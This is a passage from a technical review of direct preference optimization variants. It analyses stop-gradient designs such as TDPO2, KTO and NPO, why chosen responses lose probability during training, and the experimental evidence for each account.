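This loss falls when D(y_l) shrinks, which restrains drift on the rejected response as intended. But it also falls when D(y_w) grows, so the gradient through that term increases drift on the chosen response. D is a baseline in the derivation, and a token can exceed its baseline either because the token rises or because the baseline falls.

Zeng and colleagues preferred stability to faster training, so the second version, TDPO2, detaches the chosen drift and adds a coefficient α:

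L₂ = −log σ( m + αβ · sg(D(y_w)) − αβD(y_l) )

The detached term still affects the size of the update. A larger D(y_w) raises the value inside σ, which shrinks the weight on every remaining gradient. The stop-gradient does not apply to the margin m, so both log-probabilities still contribute gradient through it, as they do in DPO. One drawback is that TDPO2, unlike TDPO1, is not a maximum-likelihood fit under the token-level derivation, because the stop-gradient and α were added later and do not follow from that derivation.

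### The effect on a single token

The effect of the stop-gradient is easiest to see in the logits at one position. Write e for the vector with 1 at the token that occurs and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of that token's log-probability is e − π_θ, and the gradient of the KL term is π_θ − π_ref. Adding them with the signs in each loss gives the direction of the update, leaving out β and the weight from the sigmoid:

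| Loss | Push at a chosen token | Push at a rejected token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | e − π_θ | −(e − π_θ) |
| TDPO1 | e − π_ref | −(e − π_ref) |
| TDPO2, α = 1 | e − π_θ | −(e − π_ref) |

In TDPO1, the current policy cancels out of the gradient on both the chosen and rejected sides. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen token a probability of 0.5 and training has raised it to 0.9. DPO scales its update to the token's logit by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while TDPO1 scales it by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. TDPO1's factor stays fixed as the token's probability approaches 1, so only the sigmoid weight can shrink the update. The stop-gradient in TDPO2 restores DPO's factor on the chosen side, so the update shrinks as the token's probability rises.

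The squeezing effect explains why Zeng and colleagues kept the gradient on the rejected side. When DPO pushes a rejected token down, it raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token that is already ahead gains the most. TDPO raises them in proportion to their reference probabilities, which do not change during training. Probability still concentrates on the leading token, but that token's growing lead no longer speeds up the process. If the two leading alternatives had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in the reference model and now have 0.85 and 0.10, DPO widens the difference between their logits at a rate of 0.75 and TDPO at a rate of 0.4.

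At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so all three rows of the table are the same. The choice between TDPO1 and TDPO2 matters only after training has changed the policy.

### What the TDPO experiments isolate

Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive IMDb reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They plotted reward against sequential KL divergence every 100 steps. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence, and TDPO2 did better than TDPO1. When they ran TDPO2 with α at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, the larger values made the reward hard to improve.

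The run at α = 1 is the important one here, because TDPO2 then differs from TDPO1 only in the stop-gradient. However, the comparison covers only one old model on an easy task, and the results are curves without error bars.

For their other experiments they set α to 0.5. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and measured how accurate its responses were relative to the chosen ones in the test set, a measure they do not define further. They also measured the entropy of 25 sampled responses, where higher values mean more varied output. The comparison included f-DPO, a variant of DPO with a different divergence:

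| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2, α = 0.5 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Nearly all of the gain in entropy came with TDPO1, which has no stop-gradient, while 7.25 of the 7.90 points gained in accuracy came with the move to TDPO2. That move detaches the chosen drift, but it also halves the gradient through the rejected drift and halves the influence of both drifts on the weight. A run of TDPO1 with its drift terms multiplied by 0.5 would have separated the effect of the stop-gradient from that of the other changes, but the table has no such run. The same confound affects the MT-Bench comparison, where GPT-4 preferred TDPO2's answers to those of the other methods.

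### Later comparisons

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, compared the two versions again while testing a method of their own, and TDPO2's advantage did not reappear. On IMDb, with the same base model and α = 0.7, TDPO2 allowed slightly more divergence than TDPO1 without reaching higher rewards. They also trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic-HH and scored it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of reasoning and instruction-following tests, and trained StarCoder-1B to write programs. For the programs, "pass@1" is the chance that one attempt is correct and "pass@100" the chance that at least one of 100 is:

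| Test | Before | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 7.22 | 5.74 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 12.22 | 14.61 | 14.46 | 13.30 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 38.41 | 46.34 | 46.34 | 45.73 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 17.83 | 21.36 | 21.58 | 19.93 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | 59.60 | 62.40 | 61.60 | 62.00 |

TDPO2 trails TDPO1 by 1.2 and 1.7 points at pass@1, but the two are within about half a point of each other at pass@100. This would be consistent with TDPO2 producing more varied but individually less reliable attempts, although the differences at pass@100 are too small to establish this.

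These runs come close to isolating the stop-gradient. For the dialogue experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues report α = 0.5 for both versions, although TDPO1's published loss has no α. If they did add α to TDPO1, the leaderboard comparison isolates the stop-gradient, and the version with the stop-gradient does slightly worse. If their code did not use it, the comparison has the same confound as the original comparison.

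Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, added TDPO as a baseline when they tested a method that gives each token its own reward. They used newer models and stronger benchmarks. All figures below are win rates in per cent, and the name in brackets is the reward model or dataset that supplied the preferences:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO / TDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO / TDPO | MT-Bench, DPO / TDPO |
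|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (PairRM) | 41.7 / 40.7 | 30.4 / 30.2 | 37.5 / 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (ArmoRM) | 40.8 / 41.3 | 36.2 / 36.7 | 46.3 / 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (ArmoRM) | 29.6 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 23.1 | 29.4 / 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B (ArmoRM) | 40.8 / 41.5 | 26.4 / 27.0 | 43.1 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only (UltraFeedback) | 9.9 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 11.7 | 19.5 / 15.7 |

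TDPO scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in four of the five settings and lower on MT-Bench in three. These scores don't establish that TDPO's gains vanish on better models, because the TDPO runs used DPO's settings with a KL-penalty scale of only 0.01. If that scale is α, 99% of the push at a rejected token is the ordinary DPO push, so the two methods could hardly have differed. It is also unclear which version of TDPO Zhu and colleagues trained, since their list of related losses gives TDPO1's, which has neither the coefficient nor the stop-gradient. Their results therefore provide little evidence about TDPO at the strengths its inventors used, and no evidence about the effect of the stop-gradient.

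CHiP, a method for reducing false statements in models that describe images, borrows the operator itself. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combine DPO on whole responses with preferences over text segments, preferences over pairs of images, and a token-level term:

γ [ sg(βD(y_w)) − βD(y_l) ]

In TDPO2, the detached drift is inside the sigmoid, so it changes the weight on the other gradients. The CHiP formula, as printed, instead adds the detached drift directly to the loss, where it has no effect on any gradient, so removing it would not change training.

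The sign is also a problem, because minimizing this expression increases D(y_l) and so drives the policy away from the reference model along rejected responses, the opposite of what TDPO2 does. With the published settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the term has a constant weight of 0.05. The released code may place the term differently. Christopoulou and colleagues also print their drift terms with the opposite sign from TDPO1, so anyone reimplementing the idea should check the sign against the original derivation.

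Fu and colleagues tested CHiP with different components removed, using LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters and about 5,000 preference pairs. On Object HalBench, which counts descriptions that mention absent objects, the full method had an error rate of 4.92%, compared with 11.03% for DPO. Removing the token-level term raised the rate from 4.92% to 6.08%, or from 8.55% to 9.76% when the segment-level term was already gone. The token-level term thus seems to lower the error rate by about one percentage point on a benchmark with 300 test instances. They only removed the whole term and never tested it with gradients flowing through the chosen drift.

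Of the four papers, only the original one contains a comparison that clearly isolates the stop-gradient, and none of them detaches the chosen log-probability.

### A detached baseline that favours neither side

TDPO2 takes its baseline from the chosen response alone. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable, uses a single baseline for both labels. This baseline, z, is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model, and the gradient does not pass through it. An acceptable response with log-ratio r contributes σ(β(r − z)) to the objective and an unacceptable one contributes σ(β(z − r)), with a separate coefficient for each label.

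If gradient flowed through z, acceptable responses would push the overall divergence down and unacceptable ones would push it up, regardless of what the divergence should be. With z detached, it only determines which responses receive the strongest push. For both labels, the size of that push is proportional to σ(β(r − z)) · σ(β(z − r)), which is 0.25 when r equals z and about 0.045 when they are 30 apart at β = 0.1. Acceptable and unacceptable responses both receive gradient through their own log-probabilities, so KTO is symmetric in this respect, and its stop-gradient is not evidence for a one-sided design.

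### Learning only from what to avoid

The argument for detaching the chosen log-probability is that a preference label only ranks two responses, so the preferred one may still be bad. If both are poor, or if another model wrote the preferred one in a style the policy should not copy, raising its probability trains the policy to imitate a response it shouldn't. With the chosen side detached, the loss only pushes down the rejected response, and probability moves towards the policy's most likely outputs. This could even be an advantage if the policy's own answers are already better than the chosen ones in the dataset.

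Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this situation is not typical, because DPO's main score depended far more on the quality of the chosen responses than on that of the rejected ones. A chosen-detached design uses the chosen responses only to scale the gradient from the rejected ones, so the model does not learn directly from the more valuable half of such a dataset.

The chosen-detached design also penalizes text that both responses share. In the earlier example of two summaries that differ only in a date, it lowers the probability of the whole rejected summary, including every sentence that also appears in the good one.

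Under the first-order formulas, Yang and colleagues' gradient estimates for UltraFeedback imply that a small chosen-detached step on a single pair would widen its margin in 81.7% of cases and lower the chosen response's log-probability in 71.4%. A developer who watched only the margin would think training was going well. The symmetric design lowers the chosen log-probability only under the stricter condition for displacement.

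### Detached or deleted

A designer who wants to train on rejected responses alone can also delete the chosen log-ratio from the loss. This produces, up to a constant factor, negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss for unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−βr_l)

Unlearning often has no preferred answer to detach. The NPO gradient is 2σ(βr_l)∇log π_θ(y_l | x). Its weight, 2σ(βr_l), starts at 1 and automatically falls towards zero as the rejected response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

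The chosen-detached design has a worse brake in the case where a brake is most needed. Its weight depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it shrinks only if the chosen response holds up while the rejected one falls. The table gives the sigmoid factor in each loss at β = 0.1, without the constants in front:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen detached | Chosen deleted |
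|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +10 | −20 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| −15 | −20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the chosen response has fallen almost as far as the rejected one. The factor has dropped to about a quarter of its starting value with the chosen term deleted, but only to three quarters with it detached. In the detached case, each further step may pull the chosen response down again. Keeping the chosen value in the loss therefore helps only when the chosen response is not being displaced, so deletion is the safer choice for this one-sided design.

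Neither version addresses the resting-point problem, in which training can end with the policy always giving the answer that most raters rejected.

### Why sampling from the current policy can help

These problems depend on where the rejected responses come from. Suppose a model answers a question that has a correct answer, a checker marks each sampled answer right or wrong, and training only pushes down the wrong ones. This is a negative-only form of reinforcement learning. Because π∇log π equals ∇π, the average step over the policy's own samples is

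−Σ_wrong π_θ(y | x) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = −∇P(wrong) = ∇P(correct).

On average, pushing down the model's current mistakes is the same as directly raising its chance of being correct. Pushing up only its correct samples has the same average effect, so with fresh samples and equal weights, the choice of which side to stop mainly affects how noisy the updates are.

A fixed dataset has no such guarantee. Suppose that the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, makes a common mistake with probability 0.5 and a rare one with probability 0.2, and that its logits are free parameters. If the dataset happens to contain only the rare mistake as a rejected response, a unit step changes the log-probabilities as in the third column. The fourth column gives the average step when the model samples its own answers:

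| Answer | Probability | Fixed data, rare mistake rejected | Own samples, all mistakes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Common mistake | 0.5 | +0.32 | −0.13 |
| Rare mistake | 0.2 | −0.98 | −0.04 |

When the model trains on the fixed data, the common mistake gains the most probability, as the most likely token did in the earlier three-token example, and nothing in the dataset corrects it. When the model trains on its own samples, it produces the common mistake half the time, so training pushes that mistake down most often. If probability moves to a new mistake, that mistake starts to appear in the samples.

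Sampling from the model also limits how far training pushes a response down, because a response that has become very unlikely is hardly ever sampled. In a fixed dataset, the same response appears in every epoch, however unlikely it has become.

The guarantee holds only on average. A single sample of the rare mistake produces the step in the third column, so small batches or large learning rates can still do damage. Reinforcement learning systems often take several steps on each batch, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. If the model is almost never correct, ∇P(correct) is close to zero, so negative-only training mainly moves probability from some mistakes to others.

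### Fresh samples in preference pairs

Preference pairs are harder than right-or-wrong labels, because whether a response is rejected depends on its opponent. The two-answer example, again with 70% of raters preferring A, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, makes the difference concrete. Extending the earlier calculation gives:

| Source of the pair | Ratio π(A)/π(B) under the chosen-detached update |
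|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | No stable value; falls to zero if it starts below 0.39 |
| Both responses from the current policy | No stable value; falls to zero if it starts below 0.39 |
| Chosen from fixed data, rejected from the current policy | Settles at 4,800 |

In the third row, the chosen response is A in 70% of pairs, the rejected response is sampled from the policy, and pairs of identical answers are dropped. The upward push on log R is proportional to 0.7 · σ(−β log R) and the downward push to 0.3 · σ(β log R), with the same factor π(A)π(B) in both. They balance at R = (7/3)^(1/β), which is the ordinary DPO solution, and training returns to that point from either side. The one-sided design therefore recovers the Bradley–Terry answer under this sampling scheme, while symmetric DPO on the same stream of pairs settles at 2.2, as shown earlier.

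The second row fails although every response in it is fresh. If A is rare, almost every sampled A meets a B and loses 30% of the time, while a sampled B seldom meets an A and so is seldom rejected. Per sample, the better answer is rejected more often simply because it is rare. In the third row the chance of rejection is 0.3 for a sampled A and 0.7 for a sampled B, however common each is. (Tajwar and colleagues also drew both responses from the current policy, but they kept both gradients, which avoids this failure.)

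Dropping pairs of identical responses also matters. In the symmetric design, the two gradients of such a pair cancel. With the chosen response detached, the same pair pushes the answer's probability down at half strength, even though the rater's data favoured it. If a designer keeps these pairs, the balance condition becomes σ(β log R) = 1/2, so the ratio returns to 1, the reference model's value, whatever the raters prefer.

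## Why the chosen response loses probability, and whether a stop-gradient prevents it

Designers who stop or weaken the rejected gradient mostly do so to prevent displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training. Displacement also occurs in large models. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both dropped steadily under DPO in a model with 340 billion parameters, even when the chosen responses were good. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the rejected gradient, the similarity of the paired responses, or the way the model represents them.

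To first order, a small DPO step on a single pair lowers the chosen response's probability only if w·l exceeds ‖w‖². Detaching the rejected response removes the w·l term, whatever made it large. Under every account that concerns a single pair, a small step with the rejected response detached should therefore not lower the chosen response's probability. The accounts still differ on when the problem arises, what drawbacks the remedy has, and whether better data would work as well.

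### A steep derivative is not a large update

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, blame the shape of the loss. They write x₁ for the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio of the rejected response. The loss and its derivatives are then

L = −log[ x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ]

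∂L/∂x₁ = −(1/x₁) · βx₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

∂L/∂x₂ = +(1/x₂) · βx₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

The derivatives of the loss with respect to x₁ and x₂ differ in magnitude by the factor x₁/x₂. If the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has dropped to a hundredth, the loss is 200 times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one, and that it teaches a model to avoid rejected responses but does little to teach it to produce chosen ones. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments.

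The derivatives are correct, but the earlier reply to Cho and colleagues also applies here, because training updates the parameters and not the probabilities directly. In the gradient with respect to the parameters, the chain rule multiplies 1/x₁ by x₁ and 1/x₂ by x₂. These factors cancel, so the gradients of the two log-probabilities have coefficients of equal size, however small the rejected probability becomes.

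Taken literally, this account does not predict displacement. The derivative with respect to x₁ is negative everywhere, so gradient descent on the two ratios would always raise x₁, even if slowly. Feng and colleagues do note that the two gradients partly counteract each other when the responses are similar, but this effect comes from the overlap w·l, which does not appear in their derivatives.

A weaker version of the argument holds. *3D-Properties* (2024) repeats the derivative argument and finds no sign of numerical instability in single tokens, but maintains that the imbalance matters over a whole sequence. With only two possible tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length 0.14 when the token's probability is 0.9 and length 1.40 when it is 0.01. Lowering a rejected token's probability therefore lengthens its gradient, but never beyond the limit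 of √2 noted earlier.

According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, the shared weight is often too large to suppress the gradient of rejected responses that are already unlikely, so that gradient stays large and noisy. A longer rejected gradient makes displacement easier, because displacement in a single step requires the cosine of the angle between the chosen and rejected gradients to exceed the ratio of their lengths, ‖w‖/‖l‖. If the rejected gradient is ten times as long as the chosen one, a cosine of just over 0.1 is enough. If the two were equally long, as *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) assumes in its analysis, single-step displacement could not occur, because the cosine would have to exceed 1.

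### Shared words after the point of difference

To find what makes the two gradients overlap, Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that are identical except for one token in the middle, such as "positive" in one and "negative" in the other.

Before the differing token, both responses have the same context and next token, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel. At the differing token, the chosen log-probability rises by 1, minus the chosen token's probability, plus the rejected token's. (Yuan and colleagues print the two probabilities with their signs exchanged, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) After the differing token, the responses share the same words in different contexts. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model is more confident about this shared ending after the chosen word than after the rejected one, and that an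 update in one context carries over fully to the other. Under these assumptions, each token of the ending loses probability in the chosen response, because the model is less confident about it in the rejected response, which makes the downward push stronger.

The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose the two competing tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the chosen one gains 0.9 in log-probability. If each later position has two possible tokens, a shared token with probability 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected one loses 0.02. The chosen response as a whole then loses probability only if more than 45 such tokens follow. If the shared token's probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.3, each one loses 0.24, and four are enough.

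With the rejected response detached, each token in the first case gains 0.02 in the chosen response instead of losing 0.02. But it gains 0.04 in the rejected response, so the margin starts to shrink at 45 tokens, the same length at which the symmetric design starts to lower the chosen response's probability.

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response's log-probability rose only when the answer was a single word. It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when the continuation was "sentiment based on my judgement". In a version where the answers shared words, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while some of the gradients for identical words were almost parallel.

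### The DPO-Positive remedy

Pal and colleagues had already linked displacement to near-identical pairs in 2024, and they proposed a loss called DPO-Positive (DPOP) to correct it. As Cho and colleagues restate it, the loss subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With r_w and r_l for the two log-ratios, it is

L = −log σ( β[ r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w) ] ), with λ > 0.

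While r_w is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Once r_w is negative, the bracket becomes (1 + λ)r_w − r_l, so the chosen gradient gets 1 + λ times the weight of the rejected one, without a stop-gradient. The chosen response then rises if w·l is below (1 + λ)‖w‖². In the earlier example with ‖w‖² = 1, ‖l‖² = 4 and w·l = 1.5, setting λ to 1 makes the chosen response rise by 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5, and the rejected response still falls, now by 1.

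Cho and colleagues correctly object that the DPOP loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. They also say that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability approaches zero. This describes the penalty's value but not its gradient, because the weight on the chosen gradient jumps to 1 + λ as soon as the chosen response's probability drops below its reference value.

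Yuan and colleagues' training runs support the remedy, at least in its effect on likelihoods. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. DPOP and three other losses with an explicit term for the chosen response consistently raised its log-probability.

### Representations

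Shared words cannot explain displacement between responses of a single token, which Razin and colleagues observed in all their runs. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in one token. After an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average of the largest fall during training:

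| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. The third row is benign because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other three rows, part of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the fine-tuning stage and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

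These results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues' theorem that DPO raises a single chosen token. The difference lies in which parameters move. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector, its unembedding. The theorem keeps the hidden embedding frozen. In a full model it moves too, along W_w − W_l, the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. To first order, this movement changes the log-probability of any token z by

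(W_z − W̄) · (W_w − W_l),

where W̄ is the average unembedding, weighted by the current probabilities.

An example in one dimension shows how preferring No to Never can promote Yes. Suppose that the hidden embedding can move only along a line on which Yes lies at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Other features, fixed here, set their probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so W̄ is −0.7. The three designs then have these effects:

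| Design | Movement | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +1.0 | −0.30 | −1.30 | +1.70 |
| Rejected-detached | −0.3 | +0.09 | +0.39 | −0.51 |
| Chosen-detached | +1.3 | −0.39 | −1.69 | +2.21 |

The direction from Never to No also points towards Yes, so the symmetric step strengthens Yes, the opposite answer. The rejected-detached step moves away from Yes and raises both negative answers, Never more than No. In a real model, training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the chosen token up, so displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden embedding outweighs that push. In Yuan and colleagues' one-word sentiment test, the movement evidently did not outweigh it.

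For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the model's hidden embeddings. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the displacement condition w·l > ‖w‖², with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues obtain it by setting certain coefficients to one. These coefficients depend on the model's token probabilities and are mostly positive in practice. The score is therefore an estimate of gradient entanglement that takes little compute, not a competing explanation of displacement.

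The CHES score predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Pal and colleagues had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict displacement. Near-identical wording can cause displacement, as in the sentiment test, but does not account for most of it in ordinary preference data.

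Length is part of the reason. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. If every hidden embedding were the same vector, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected response had more tokens. Real embeddings differ, but for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of their inner products were positive.

### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues' safety experiment shows a practical effect of displacement. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled them. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals.

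After DPO training only on refusals, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B's chat version refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented it, and raised refusal rates more than the supervised loss did. This is the best evidence that the data matter, since the loss on the remaining pairs was still fully symmetric. But the filter has to discard most of the data, because refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

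Razin and colleagues did not try a stop-gradient. The one-dimensional example suggests that detaching the rejected response would help when both responses are refusals, because a rejected-detached step tends to raise the probability of both, and making the less preferred refusal more likely does no harm. It could do harm when both responses comply with the unsafe request, because it would train the model to imitate a chosen response that is itself unsafe. With the symmetric design, refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on such pairs.

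*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) agrees with earlier work that pairs the model represents as similar are poorly suited to a margin-based loss, but argues that they may still hold useful local information, so discarding them wastes data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats the fall in the probabilities of both responses as a tendency of the DPO objective and tries to prevent it by changing the divergence that ties the policy to the reference model.

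### Squeezing from unlikely responses

Ren and Sutherland attribute more of the drop to the rejected response's gradient. In their DPO runs, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses. They explain this by the squeezing effect, which they expect to be strongest when the rejected response is already improbable and the model's predictions are sharply peaked. Both conditions are common when training on a fixed dataset written by other models or people. Probabilities also fell further after longer supervised fine-tuning.

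With free logits, as shown earlier, squeezing at the position where the chosen and rejected tokens compete cannot lower the chosen token's probability without a contribution from other positions. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.3, an unlikely rejected token 0.01 and a third token 0.69. The upward push raises the chosen token's log-probability by 0.97, and one downward push on the rejected token lowers it by 0.26. If four positions in the rejected response acted on these same logits, the chosen token would lose probability overall. A longer rejected response has more such positions, which fits the pattern in the CHES scores.

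*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the idea to other methods with negative gradients, including unlearning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) confirms that when the negative term acts alone, probability moves towards alternatives the model already gives high probability. It warns against extrapolating from a single update to a whole training run, because the positive term can change the outcome as the model changes.

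### Interference between pairs

All the accounts so far concern one pair, or at most a pair and the responses around it. A dataset has thousands of pairs that share parameters. If c_j is the shared weight of pair j, a step on a whole batch changes the chosen log-probability of pair i by the learning rate times

Σ_j c_j (w_i·w_j) − Σ_j c_j (w_i·l_j).

Detaching the rejected responses removes the second sum. The first remains, and it can be negative if the gradients for the chosen responses of different pairs point in opposing directions.

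Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed interference directly. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probabilities of other responses barely changed, except that one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became more likely. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

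This conflicts with their own theorem, under which DPO must raise the probability of a response that wins every comparison in the data, because the policy always implies a win rate below 100%. But the theorem treats each response as if it had its own parameters, which leaves out every product between different responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to correlations in meaning. That is plausible, but they used ordinary DPO, so the falls could have come from either sum, and a stop-gradient would remove only the second.

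Yang and colleagues measured displacement on test pairs, and Yuan and colleagues' summarization curves also come from an evaluation set. The model does not train on these responses, so any change in their probability is interference from updates on other pairs. A step with the rejected response detached is guaranteed to raise the probability of the chosen response only for the pair it trains on, so the guarantee does not cover these measurements.

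A different guarantee applies to the training batch as a whole. If each chosen response's change counts in proportion to its pair's shared weight, the total under the rejected-detached design is the learning rate times

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j (w_i·w_j) = ‖Σ_j c_j w_j‖²,

which is never negative. At the start of training all the weights are equal, so a small enough full-batch step cannot lower the plain average of the chosen log-probabilities either. Symmetric DPO has the corresponding guarantee only for the gaps. Kim and colleagues' experiment would test this directly if someone repeated it with the rejected log-probabilities detached: some chosen responses could still fall, but not the average.

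An individual chosen response can lose probability even without any gradient from the rejected responses. The questions "Is 17 prime?" and "Is 15 prime?" look alike to a weak model, and their correct answers are Yes and No. If both questions share one set of logits, which gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.4, the squared gradient lengths are 0.32 for Yes and 0.72 for No, and the inner product of the two gradients is −0.48. The rejected responses in this example are longer texts that affect the update only through the weights on the chosen gradients. With both weights equal to 1, the log-probability of Yes, the chosen answer to the first question, changes by 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, and that of No changes by 0.72 − 0.48 = +0.24.

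The average can also fall later in training. If the second pair's weight has dropped to 0.2 while the first pair's is still 0.5, Yes gains 0.064 and No loses 0.096. Real training has another source of interference, because each step uses a small batch and the guarantee does not cover chosen responses outside that batch.

### Evidence from training without a rejected gradient

No run of the rejected-detached design is known. The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, though this also drops the shared weight. Ren and Sutherland write that confidence in the chosen response "rarely drops" during such training, in contrast to DPO. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) plots log-probabilities under supervised fine-tuning and under its own preference method, for a model that processes images and text.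 The log-probability of the reference answers rose steadily under fine-tuning, as that of the chosen responses did in Tajwar and colleagues' runs. Under the preference method, the log-probability of the preferred responses stayed roughly level while that of the rejected ones fell.

Interference among chosen responses therefore seems to be weak in practice, at least on average, probably because the chosen responses in a dataset share a language, format and style, so learning one usually helps with the others. Evidence from partial detachment also suggests this, since the gates in *Gradient-Gated DPO* raised the chosen log-probability in every combination of model and dataset tested.

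Chosen responses thus lose probability mainly because of the rejected gradient, and the similarity between the model's representations of the two responses determines the size of this effect. A stop-gradient on the rejected response should prevent most displacement, though individual chosen responses may still lose probability. However, as the first-order formulas showed, it narrows the margin on the pairs where it is most needed.

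## Whether better-behaved likelihoods give better models

Detaching the rejected response should keep most chosen responses from losing probability. But users see only the text the model generates, and its typical answers can improve even as it becomes less likely to reproduce one particular good answer.

### How closely quality follows chosen likelihood

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason to expect a fall. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses came first and worked perfectly, so that the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then

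E[log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

which is zero before preference training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. If the reference model splits its probability equally between a good answer and a mediocre one, and training moves the split to 80:20, the average log-ratio drops to −0.22 although the model has improved.

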